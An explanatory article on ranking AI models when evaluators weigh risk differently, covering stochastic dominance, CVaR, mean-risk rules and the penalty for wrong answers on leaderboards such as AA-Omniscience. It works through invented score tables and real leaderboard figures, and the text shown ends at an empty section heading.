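# Ranking AI models when evaluators disagree about how much risk matters

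## What is compared when two AI models are ranked?

An AI leaderboard ranks AI models, most often language models, by their results on a shared test. Developers cite their rank when they announce a model, and organisations consult leaderboards when choosing one. Most leaderboards give each model a single score and sort by it. Two people can accept all the results behind those scores and still want the models in a different order, because one is more concerned about rare, bad failures.

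Economists faced the same difficulty in comparing investments. One of their answers was stochastic dominance, a family of conditions under which one option is better for every person in a stated class, despite their differences. If the conditions fail, the people in the class do not all agree on which option is better, and the two stay unranked. When stochastic dominance is applied to AI, the people in the class are evaluators, meaning anyone who judges models from test results, with their own view of how much bad outcomes matter. A deployer is a person or organisation that chooses a model and uses it.

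### From many scores to one number

A test gives a model many tasks and scores its performance on each. The model's score distribution is how often it gets each score. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) treat this distribution much as a financial economist treats the returns on a portfolio, with a typical value, a spread and a tail of bad outcomes. Leaderboards usually report only one summary of the distribution, either a mean or a win rate.

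The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the evaluations fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. The company warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

A win rate is how often one model beats another head to head. LMArena, now called Arena, shows people two models' answers and asks which they prefer. Its leaderboard software, *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. The two kinds of summary can be combined. About 15% of the Intelligence Index comes from AA-Briefcase, a test built on long office projects, whose main score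 is a rating fitted to pairwise comparisons.

An invented example shows what each summary leaves out. Four models attempt the same ten tasks, and each attempt is scored from 0 to 10. Each task is equally likely to resemble the deployer's next job.

| Model | Scores, lowest to highest | Mean | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 5 |
| B | 0, 6, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 7.5 | 0 |
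| C | 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| D | 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 7.0 | 3 |

B has the higher mean and also wins head to head. If one score is drawn at random from each model's list, independently, B wins 69 of the 100 possible pairs, ties 14 and loses 17, for a win rate of 76% when a tie counts as half a win. The win rate depends on how the scores are paired. If the same tasks were hard for both models, so that the two lists matched in the order printed, B's win rate would be 85%.

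B's zero has little effect on either number. If that score rose from 0 to 4, the win rate against A would stay at exactly 76%, because 4 is still lower than any of A's scores. A win rate counts every loss equally, whether it is narrow or catastrophic. The mean would rise only from 7.5 to 7.9, as it would if B scored one point higher on each of four other tasks. Nitsure and colleagues found something similar in real scores. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last under every other ordering they tried.

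The example works only with graded scores. On a pass/fail test, the pass rate determines the whole score distribution, so everyone who prefers passing to failing will rank the models the same way.

### Putting a number on caution

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, u, which turns each score into the value an evaluator places on it. The evaluator compares models by their mean utility instead of their mean score. If u is a straight line, both methods rank the models the same way, and the evaluator is risk-neutral. If u is concave, each extra point is worth less than the one before it, so the evaluator is risk-averse and prefers a certain score of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10.

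A convenient concave utility function is u(x) = −exp(−ax), where a higher value of a means more aversion to risk. With a = 0.3, scores of 0, 5 and 10 have utilities of −1, about −0.223 and about −0.050. Raising a score from 0 to 5 therefore adds about 0.777 to utility, roughly 4.5 times the 0.173 added by raising it from 5 to 10.

Utilities are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into scores. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed score that the evaluator would find exactly as good as the model's distribution of scores. For this utility function, it equals −(1/a) times the natural logarithm of the mean of exp(−a × score). At a = 0.3, B's certainty equivalent is 5.77, which is 1.73 below its mean of 7.5. This difference is the risk premium, the amount of average score the evaluator would give up to remove the uncertainty. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small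 and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, relates this premium to a measure of risk aversion that equals a for this utility function.

| Model | Risk-neutral (mean) | a = 0.05 | a = 0.126 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 6.97 | 6.94 | 6.84 |
| B | 7.50 | 7.31 | 6.94 | 5.77 |
| C | 6.50 | 6.46 | 6.39 | 6.24 |
| D | 7.00 | 6.91 | 6.76 | 6.41 |

B goes from first place to last as a rises, on the same forty scores. Its tie with A comes where the two models' sums of exp(−a × score) are equal:

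exp(−5a) + 2exp(−6a) + 3exp(−7a) + 4exp(−8a) = 1 + exp(−6a) + 3exp(−8a) + 5exp(−9a)

At a = 0.126, both sides equal about 4.173. Evaluators with a lower a prefer B, and those with a higher a prefer A. An evaluator at this switch point values the first five points of score 1.9 times as much as the last five. That seems a fairly ordinary degree of caution for, say, a deployer whose customers would notice a zero.

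This attitude to risk belongs to the evaluator and is distinct from the risk-taking a model shows in its own choices. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) and *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's risk-taking by giving models gambles and risky decisions.

### Looking at the worst cases directly

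Many evaluators would rather not write down a utility function. They can look at the worst outcomes in the distribution instead, and there are two common ways to do this.

A quantile is the score at a given position in the list. The 20% quantile is the lowest score such that at least 20% of tasks score at or below it, which is 6 for both A and B. On a short list, a small change in the level can change the quantile a lot. B's 10% quantile is 0, but its quantile just above the 10% level is 6. A quantile also doesn't show how low the scores below it are. A and B have the same 20% quantile, although A has a 5 below it and B has a 0.

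Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fixes both faults by averaging the scores over a chosen worst share of cases. At 10% it is 5 for A and 0 for B; at 20% it is 5.5 for A and 3 for B. If the share does not cover a whole number of tasks, only part of the last task is counted. B's CVaR at 15% includes all of the 0 and half of the 6, which gives (0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.15 = 2. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that this definition works for discrete distributions like these as well as for continuous ones, and that the result changes continuously with the share chosen. They define CVaR as a loss, but here it is an average score, so higher is better.

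Researchers already use CVaR on language models. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a model's possible answers, reports the average over the worst tenth of prompts, which is the calculation just made for A and B. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harm, ranks models by CVaR at the 95% level, meaning the average harm over the worst 5% of prompts. Three AI judges scored the harm, and dropping any one of them changed the order little or not at all. This is some evidence that a worst-case ranking need not depend on one judge, but it does not show whether 5% was the right share.

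The ranking depends on the share of worst tasks that CVaR averages. Over the worst half of tasks, A still beats B by 6.2 to 6.0, but over the worst 60%, B leads by 6.5 to 6.33. At 100%, CVaR is the mean. An evaluator who chooses a share is therefore choosing an attitude to risk, much as they would by choosing a value of a.

The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, is a poor substitute. *CreditAudit* (2026) points out that two models with similar spread can perform very differently, with one steadily moderate and the other mostly strong but occasionally collapsing. A collapse does more damage when a model works through many steps without supervision, since one malformed output can break everything after it.

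### Rankings with gaps

A total ranking orders every pair of models or declares them tied. Here the mean gives a total ranking, with B first, A and D tied, and C last. Arena gives every model its own rank, without ties, and shows the statistical uncertainty as a separate range of possible ranks.

A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose an evaluator calls one model better only if it is at least as good on both the mean and the worst tenth, and strictly better on one of them. A then ranks above C, and also above D, which has the same mean as A but a worse score on the worst tenth. The other four pairs are unranked, including every pair that involves B. This rule is rough because it uses only two features of each distribution, while stochastic dominance compares the full distributions.

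An unranked pair is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, even a slight improvement to A would put it ahead. Under this rule, adding 0.2 to every score of A leaves the pair unranked, because A's mean rises only to 7.2, still below B's 7.5.

### Why evaluators disagree

A deployer can prefer A to B without being risk-averse. Suppose A scores 7 on the task where B scores 0, and a risk-neutral deployer thinks that task matters more than the others. A's weighted mean stays at 7 whatever weight the task receives, because its other nine scores also average 7. B's weighted mean falls as the weight grows, and equals A's when the task carries 16% of the weight instead of 10%. Above 16%, the deployer picks A, as a risk-averse evaluator would, but for a different reason. The reason matters in practice because the risk-neutral deployer needs a test that better matches their own work, while the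 risk-averse evaluator needs to see the whole distribution of scores.

Real leaderboards show that evaluators who disagree about which tasks matter most can rank the same models differently. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall on the Intelligence Index, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that LMArena's rankings vary substantially between categories of prompt, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing. The mix of tasks within a single benchmark can also decide the winner. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems drawn unevenly from 12 software projects. When Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gave each project equal weight, a different submission came first, though its lead of 1.2 percentage points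 over one of the former joint leaders was well within the uncertainty.

Evaluators may also differ over the criterion. In Huang's analysis of another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert annotators' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under an AI judge's labels. Cost can also change which model ranks first. On a third benchmark, which simulates customer service, the top choice changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the cheaper o4-mini once a dollar of cost per attempt counted for more than about 5 percentage points of success. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single Bradley–Terry rating can systematically misrepresent users who want different behaviour from a model.

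Noise in the data is a third source of disagreement. The example sets it aside by treating the ten tasks as the whole distribution. If they were instead a random sample from a larger pool, with the two models' scores drawn independently, B's half-point lead would have a standard error of about 0.95, too large to say with confidence which mean was higher. The worst outcomes are even harder to estimate, because a failure that occurs on one task in ten will be missing from 35% of ten-task samples. Real leaderboards use more tasks, but their top models' scores are closer together, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more than one model in the leading tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks.

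Two models are unresolved when the available data cannot settle their order but more data might. They are incomparable when evaluators in the stated class would disagree about their order even with unlimited data. If the scores above are the true distributions, A and B are incomparable for the class of evaluators who prefer higher scores and are not risk-seeking, because the risk-neutral evaluator in that class prefers B and the one with a = 0.3 prefers A.

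## When is one model better for every attitude to risk?

Two evaluators who disagree are enough to show that A and B are incomparable. Showing that all evaluators agree is harder, because a class such as "everyone who prefers higher scores" contains infinitely many utility functions. Stochastic dominance lets us compare the two score distributions instead of checking every function. According to Haim Levy's survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea go back to 1932, but economists developed and widely used it only from 1969–1970.

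### First-order dominance

Let F_X(t) be the share of tasks on which model X scores t or less. X first-order dominates Y if F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every score t, with strict inequality for at least one t. This means that X scores above any given t on at least as large a share of tasks as Y does.

An equivalent condition is that X's quantile is at least as high as Y's at every level. If both models attempted the same number of equally weighted tasks, we can check this by sorting each model's scores and comparing the two lists position by position. A first-order dominates C because A scores higher in five of the ten positions and the same in the other five. Scores of 6 or less make up 30% of A's scores and 50% of C's.

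The theorem behind the definition is that F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t exactly when X has at least as high a mean utility as Y under every utility function that never decreases. If F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t, we can pair the two models' sorted scores, lowest with lowest, and X's score will be at least as high as Y's in every pair. Its utility is then at least as high in every pair, so its mean utility is too. For the converse, consider an evaluator who assigns utility 1 to scores above t and 0 to all others. For this evaluator, X's mean utility is 1 − F_X(t) and Y's is 1 − F_Y(t). If X's mean utility is at least as high as Y's for every choice of t, then F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t.

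The proof pairs scores by rank, so it doesn't require A to beat C on any particular task. C could score 8 on the task where A scores 5. An evaluator who gives that task extra weight could prefer C. They would need to reweight the distributions before comparing them.

First-order dominance ranks only one of the six pairs in the example. It cannot rank A against D because they have the same mean. If one sorted list is at least as high as the other at every position and their totals are equal, the lists must be identical. *Improved Mixing of Critical Hardcore Model* (2025), a mathematical paper on a model from statistical physics, uses second-order dominance for this reason.

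### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance compares running totals from the bottom of the list. Let q_X(s) be X's quantile at level s. The integrated quantile at p is the area under q_X from 0 to p. X second-order dominates Y if its integrated quantile is at least as high for every p above 0 and up to 1, and strictly higher for at least one p. Dividing the integrated quantile by p gives CVaR, so X's CVaR is then at least as high as Y's at every share, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a share to rank the two models.

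With ten equally weighted tasks, it is enough to compare the totals of the lowest score, the lowest two, and so on.

| Lowest scores added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 17 | 24 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 | 70 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 39 | 48 | 57 | 66 | 75 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 | 34 | 41 | 49 | 57 | 65 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 | 43 | 51 | 60 | 70 |

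A's total is higher than D's in every column except the last, where they are equal, so A second-order dominates D. A also second-order dominates C, since first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. A's total is higher than B's after five scores (31 to 30) but lower after six (38 to 39). The totals are equal halfway between, at 55% of the scores, so A has the better CVaR for any smaller share and B for any larger one. B's totals also cross those of C and D.

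The totals of C and D also cross. C has the higher total for the lowest one, two and three scores, so some risk-averse evaluator must prefer C. With the same exponential utility as in the earlier table, C is preferred once a exceeds about 0.44. The table stopped at a = 0.3, and D had the higher certainty equivalent at all four values, so checking only those utility functions would wrongly suggest that every risk-averse evaluator prefers D.

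Nitsure and colleagues found the weaker condition useful for comparing real language models. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score per answer, using 5,000 samples from an instruction dataset. The models' quantile curves did not give a clear order, but their CVaR curves separated the models better.

### Why every risk-averse evaluator agrees

The theorem for second-order dominance has the same form. X has at least as high a CVaR as Y at every share exactly when it has at least as high a mean utility under every non-decreasing concave utility function. The proof goes through a third quantity, the average shortfall below a target t:

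S_X(t) = mean of max(t − X, 0)

The shortfall S_X(t) equals the area under F_X up to t. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, used convex duality to link it to the integrated quantile. The integrated quantile at p is the largest value of p·t − S_X(t) over all targets t. Likewise, S_X(t) is the largest value of p·t minus the integrated quantile at p, over all shares p. For A at p = 0.2, the best target is 6, which gives 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5.5, the CVaR found earlier. Together, the two formulas imply that one model has at least as high a CVaR as another at every share exactly when its shortfall is no larger at any target.

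An evaluator who counts points only up to a cap t has the utility function u(x) = min(x, t). This function is non-decreasing and concave, so this evaluator is risk-averse, and its mean under X is t − S_X(t). If every risk-averse evaluator finds X at least as good as Y, then the capped evaluators do too, so X's shortfall is no larger than Y's at any target.

Conversely, capped evaluators are the building blocks of all the others. On whole-number scores from 0 to 10, any utility function can be written as

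u(x) = u(0) + c₁·min(x, 1) + c₂·min(x, 2) + … + c₁₀·min(x, 10)

Here c₁₀ is the gain in utility from 9 to 10, and each other c_k is the gain from k − 1 to k minus the gain from k to k + 1. If u is concave, c₁ to c₉ are zero or positive. If u never decreases, c₁₀ is also zero or positive. Every risk-averse evaluator's mean utility is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the ten capped means, with no negative weights. If each of X's capped means is at least as high as Y's, no risk-averse evaluator can prefer Y.

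These caps also show where evaluators disagree about A and B. With a cap of 7, A averages 6.6 and B averages 6.2. With a cap of 8, both average 7.0. Evaluators prefer B only if they place enough value on the step from 8 to 9.

Hadar and Russell published a proof in 1969, as did Hanoch and Levy. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, studied distributions with equal means and outcomes in a bounded interval, which covers any test with a lowest and highest possible score. They asked when one distribution is riskier than another, and proved that three plausible answers coincide:

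- every risk-averse person prefers the other distribution;
- the riskier one is the other plus noise that averages zero at every outcome;
- moves of probability from the middle towards the tails, leaving the mean unchanged, turn the other distribution into the riskier one, at least to any desired degree of approximation.

Economists call such a move a mean-preserving spread, and two such spreads turn A into D. The first lowers one of A's 6s to 5 and raises an 8 to 9. The second lowers A's original 5 to 3 and raises another 8 to 10. Under a concave utility function, each loss at the bottom reduces utility at least as much as the equal gain at the top raises it. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a simple construction that finds a sequence of spreads between any two finite lists with equal means, provided one second-order dominates the other. If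 the means differ, some scores must also fall without a matching rise elsewhere.

The order is only partial. Rothschild and Stiglitz pointed out that when two distributions have the same mean and the difference in shortfall changes sign, some risk-averse person always prefers the first and another prefers the second.

Two quick checks can rule out dominance before any running totals are computed. A second-order dominant model must have a mean at least as high as its rival's, because the class of evaluators includes risk-neutral ones. Its worst score must also be at least as high, because CVaR approaches the worst score as the share shrinks. B has the highest mean and the lowest worst score of the four, so it can neither dominate another model nor be dominated by one. A single zero is enough to stop B from dominating, however well it scores elsewhere, and this is the main reason for relaxed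 versions of dominance.

### Single-number rules that agree with dominance

Evaluators often want one number that rises with the mean and falls with risk. Ogryczak and Ruszczynski (1997), in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models*, describe such mean-risk rules as clear and convenient, but unable to capture every risk-averse preference. At a minimum, a rule should never reverse a second-order dominance ranking, but the most familiar rule can do so.

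Suppose model E scores 5 on all ten tasks, while model F scores 5 on nine and 10 on the tenth. F first-order dominates E. F's mean is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so its mean minus standard deviation is 4.0, compared with 5.0 for E. This rule ranks E higher because F's one better score raises its standard deviation more than its mean. De Giorgi discusses this kind of conflict in finance as the (μ, σ)-paradox in *Reward-Risk Portfolio Selection and Stochastic Dominance*.

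| Rule | E | F | Can it reverse second-order dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − standard deviation | 5.00 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Mean − average distance from the mean | 5.00 | 4.60 | Yes |
| Mean − average shortfall below the mean | 5.00 | 5.05 | No |
| Mean − Gini's mean difference | 5.00 | 5.05 | No |
| Mean − average distance from the median | 5.00 | 5.00 | No |
| CVaR at 10% | 5.00 | 5.00 | No |

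Gini's mean difference is half the average gap between two scores drawn independently from the model's distribution. Subtracting it from the model's mean score gives the average of the lower of the two scores.

The rule that penalizes average distance from the mean fails because its penalty is too large. That distance is exactly twice the average shortfall below the mean, and Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that the shortfall and Gini rules are safe for any weight up to 1. Any mixture of the mean and a CVaR is also safe. A single quantile is less reliable, because it agrees with first-order dominance but can contradict second-order dominance. For example, D's 90% quantile is 9 and A's is 8, although A has second-order dominance over D.

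A safe rule can still tie two models when one dominates the other, as CVaR at 10% does for E and F and the mean does for A and D. The Gini rule, with any positive weight up to 1, always ranks the dominant model strictly higher, so no other candidate dominates its top choice.

If two models have equal means and one dominates the other, the dominant model never has the higher standard deviation. But a model can have the lower standard deviation without being better for every risk-averse evaluator. For example, a model that scores 5 on half its tasks and 9 on the other half has a mean of 7 and a variance of 4. A model that scores 2 on one task, 7 on four and 8 on five has the same mean and a variance of 3. Yet the evaluator with a = 0.3 prefers the first, giving it a certainty equivalent of 6.43 against 6.34 for the second. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that for any concave utility function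 that isn't quadratic, variance and mean utility rank some equal-mean distributions differently.

### Dominance as unanimity

Both dominance orders count X as at least as good as Y only if X's mean utility is at least as high under every utility function in a chosen set. The set of all non-decreasing functions gives first-order dominance, and the concave functions among them give second-order dominance. Removing functions from the set never reduces the number of pairs it ranks, and a set with one function ranks every pair. For instance, if every evaluator uses the exponential utility with a between 0 and 0.1, they all prefer B to A, because the preference switches at a = 0.126.

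The set can describe a group of people or one person who has not settled on a utility function. The second reading comes from work on incomplete preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard utility theory assumes that a person can compare any two options, which is called completeness. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption. Aumann (1964) corrected one of its theorems, which was false as stated. The theorem holds under any of several added conditions, one of which is that a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. Second-order dominance on whole-number scores meets this condition because the mean utilities of the ten capped evaluators define the dominance order.

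Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave the result its modern form in 2004. Under standard assumptions other than completeness, a person's preferences over gambles correspond to a set of utility functions, and the person prefers one gamble to another only when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. When the functions rank two gambles differently, the result doesn't determine which to choose. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* starts from the same kind of set and completes the ranking by using each option's lowest certainty equivalent across the set. For the four values of a in the earlier table, that would put A first at 6.84, then D, C and B. The drawback is that every comparison here depends only on the most cautious function in the set.

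### Caution about probabilities

So far every evaluator has maximised mean utility, and expressed caution only by valuing extra points less at higher scores. But someone might value each point equally and still give extra weight to the worst cases. In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker treats the value of extra points and the weight given to the worst cases as two separate parts of a risk attitude.

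Rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982, captures both. Arrange the distinct scores from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂ and so on. The value of model X is

V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ f(share of tasks scoring at least xᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 upwards

The weighting function f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. If f(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary mean utility. Yaari's dual theory of 1987 makes u a straight line, so any caution comes from f. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a formula of the same form as a standard of rational choice in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

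An evaluator with u(x) = x and f(p) = p² values every point equally but still prefers A to B. B scores at least 6 on 90% of tasks, at least 8 on 80% and at least 9 on 50%, so its value is 0 + 0.81 × 6 + 0.64 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.39. A's value is 6.46. This is the Gini rule again, because if one score reaches a level with probability p, two independent scores both reach it with probability p².

First-order dominance still holds after this change. A dominant model reaches every score at least as often, and both u and f are increasing, so its value cannot be lower. The key result for second-order dominance, due to Chew, Karni and Safra and reported in Cohen's *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models* (1995), is that a rank-dependent evaluator dislikes every mean-preserving spread exactly when u is concave and f is convex. Such evaluators therefore accept every ranking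 by second-order dominance. In *Yaari's Dual Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Maccheroni (2004) extends the unanimity idea to Yaari's theory and obtains a large family of stochastic orders.

Some evaluators who seem cautious fall outside this group. Cohen distinguishes a weaker kind of risk aversion, in which a person always prefers getting a gamble's average for certain to taking the gamble. This is the same as disliking every spread under expected utility, but not under rank-dependent utility. If u is concave, the weaker kind requires only that f(p) never exceed p, which can be true even if f isn't convex.

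Cohen illustrates the gap with a choice between two gambles that both average zero. The first gives a loss or a gain of 1,000 in 99.6% of cases, with a one in a thousand chance of losing 2 million and the same chance of winning 2 million. The second gives exactly zero in 99.6% of cases but doubles the chance of each extreme outcome. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, so everyone with a concave utility function must find the first at least as good. Cohen suspects that many people who dislike risk would choose the second. A deployer might likewise prefer a model that is steadier on nearly every task but fails disastrously on two tasks in a thousand instead of one. That preference conflicts with second-order dominance, so a deployer who holds it has reason to reject the criterion.

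### Evaluators who benefit from spread

Some users have good reason to seek risk. A person who asks a model for several answers and keeps the best one gains from its high scores and loses little from its low ones. This benefit depends on how much scores vary across repeated attempts at the same task, which a distribution of scores over different tasks does not measure. Suppose that the ten scores in the example are instead the equally likely results of one attempt at a single task.

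| Model | Lower of two attempts | One attempt | Better of two | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.46 | 7.00 | 7.54 | 7.92 |
| B | 6.39 | 7.50 | 8.61 | 8.97 |
| C | 5.79 | 6.50 | 7.21 | 7.80 |
| D | 5.96 | 7.00 | 8.04 | 9.00 |

Every column is a rank-dependent value with u(x) = x. Keeping the best of n attempts corresponds to f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is concave for n above 1. A stays ahead of C in every column, as first-order dominance guarantees. A has second-order dominance over D, but D scores higher once the user makes two attempts, because its results have the same mean as A's and are more spread out. For the same reason, every evaluator with a convex utility function finds D at least as good as A. At five attempts D also narrowly beats B because of its single 10.

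These figures assume that the user can recognise the best answer. A user who picks one of the five at random can expect the mean score, and D's mean equals A's and is half a point below B's.

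## What if evaluators disagree only about the cost of a wrong answer?

On many tests of factual knowledge, a model can answer correctly, decline to answer, or answer wrongly. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. Evaluators who accept this scoring can still disagree about L. Someone practising for a pub quiz might set it near zero, while a pharmacist checking a dose would set it much higher.

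Let c be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and w the share that it answers wrongly. Its average score is

c − Lw

These two shares describe the whole score distribution, so checking for dominance takes only two comparisons. Evaluators can disagree only if at least one model abstains on some questions. If both models answer every question, then w = 1 − c and the more accurate model wins at every L, as on the pass/fail tests discussed earlier.

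### Winning at every cost

Model X's lead over model Y is

(c_X − c_Y) − L(w_X − w_Y)

X's lead over Y changes linearly with L. Suppose X is at least as good as Y for every L ≥ 0. At L = 0 the lead is c_X − c_Y, so X must be correct at least as often as Y. X must also be wrong no more often than Y, because otherwise its lead would shrink as L grew and eventually become negative. Conversely, if X meets both conditions, it cannot fall behind Y at any L ≥ 0.

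If we consider only evaluators who penalize an error at least as much as they reward a correct answer, L starts at 1. X's lead at L = 1 is (c_X − w_X) − (c_Y − w_Y), and the slope is the same as before. X is at least as good as Y for all these evaluators exactly when w_X is no higher than w_Y and c_X − w_X is no lower than c_Y − w_Y. X can now be correct less often than Y, as long as it makes at least one fewer error for each correct answer it gives up.

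The first pair of conditions is first-order dominance. The outcomes, from worst to best, are a wrong answer, an abstention and a correct answer. X answers wrongly on a share w_X of questions, and either answers wrongly or abstains on a share 1 − c_X. First-order dominance requires that neither share exceed Y's.

The second pair is second-order dominance if the three outcomes are equally spaced, with a wrong answer at −1, an abstention at 0 and a correct answer at 1. X's average shortfall below a target of 0 is w_X. Below a target of 1, it is 2w_X for the errors plus 1 − c_X − w_X for the abstentions, or 1 − (c_X − w_X) in total. For X to dominate Y, neither shortfall may exceed Y's. The shortfall changes linearly between these targets, so no other target needs checking. The condition L ≥ 1 is concavity, meaning that the step from a wrong answer to an abstention is worth at least as much as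 the step from an abstention to a correct answer.

The equal spacing is only a convention. A hospital that loses ten times as much from an error as it gains from a correct answer has L = 10 even if it is risk-neutral. L combines the harm from an error with the evaluator's attitude to that harm, and the ranking depends only on the combination. An evaluator who is sure only that L is at least 3 can compare c − 3w instead of c − w. If L lies between two limits, checking the limits is enough, because the difference in c − Lw between two models is linear in L, so if it is positive at both limits, it is positive between them.

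If X is both correct more often and wrong more often, the two models tie at

L = (c_X − c_Y) / (w_X − w_Y)

This is the switch point, the number of extra correct answers that X gives for each extra wrong one. Evaluators with a lower L prefer X, and those with a higher L prefer Y.

### Leaderboards that penalise errors

Most leaderboards in effect set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that four of the five tests on the main leaderboard of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, clearly give no credit for "I don't know". The fifth seems to give it less credit than a fair answer containing errors. Under such scoring, a guess never does worse than declining to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, sets L to 4. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect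 p − L(1 − p) from answering and 0 from declining, so it should answer when p is at least L/(1 + L). This threshold is 80% at L = 4, 50% at L = 1 and 0% at L = 0.

AA-Omniscience is a public leaderboard with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so its net score is 100 × (c − w). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a prompt stating that declining was better than answering wrongly. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, with 36% correct. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

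Accuracy and net score still rank the models differently on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised version that Artificial Analysis released in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 puts it third, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon answers only 58% of the questions correctly.

The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Multiplying this rate by 1 − c gives w. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which, applied to the 42% of questions it did not get right, gives a wrong rate of 4.6%. The same article's figures for Opus, a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, imply that it is correct on about 65% of questions and wrong on 17%. In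 the table, the column for L = 1 shows the published net scores, and the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Correct (also the score at L = 0) | Wrong | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | −20 | −152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −4 | −108 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 40 | 12 |
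| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 40 | 27 |

No model first-order dominates another, since each model in the table gives fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model above it. But Carbon second-order dominates both Claude models. It makes fewer errors and has a higher net score, so every evaluator with an L of 1 or more should prefer it on these questions. Carbon overtakes Fable at an L of about 0.6. Argon overtakes Carbon near L = 4, although the published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 5.5.

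Opus is undominated, but its switch points with Fable and with Carbon are both near 0.6, so the three lines cross at almost the same place. Opus may rank first for a narrow range of L or for none, and we can't tell which from the rounded figures.

Evaluators can disagree sharply about two models whose net scores are nearly tied. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon was correct on 50% of questions and wrong on about 7.5%, while Astra was correct on 63% and wrong on about 19%. The scores are close only because the leaderboard uses an L of 1, which is near the models' switch point of about 1.1. Astra leads by 13 points at L = 0, and Argon leads by more than 30 at L = 4.

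The company's overall Intelligence Index does not use the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, this rule can reverse first-order dominance. At Fable's rates, accuracy contributes 6.80 points and non-hallucination 1.56, for a total of 8.36. Now suppose that, in every hundred questions, the model correctly answers one more that it used to decline and makes the same errors. Accuracy rises to 69%, but the total falls to 8.35 because the same errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The drop is tiny, but every evaluator who prefers correct answers to abstentions would consider the change an improvement, and the net score would rise by one point.

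### When some errors cost more than others

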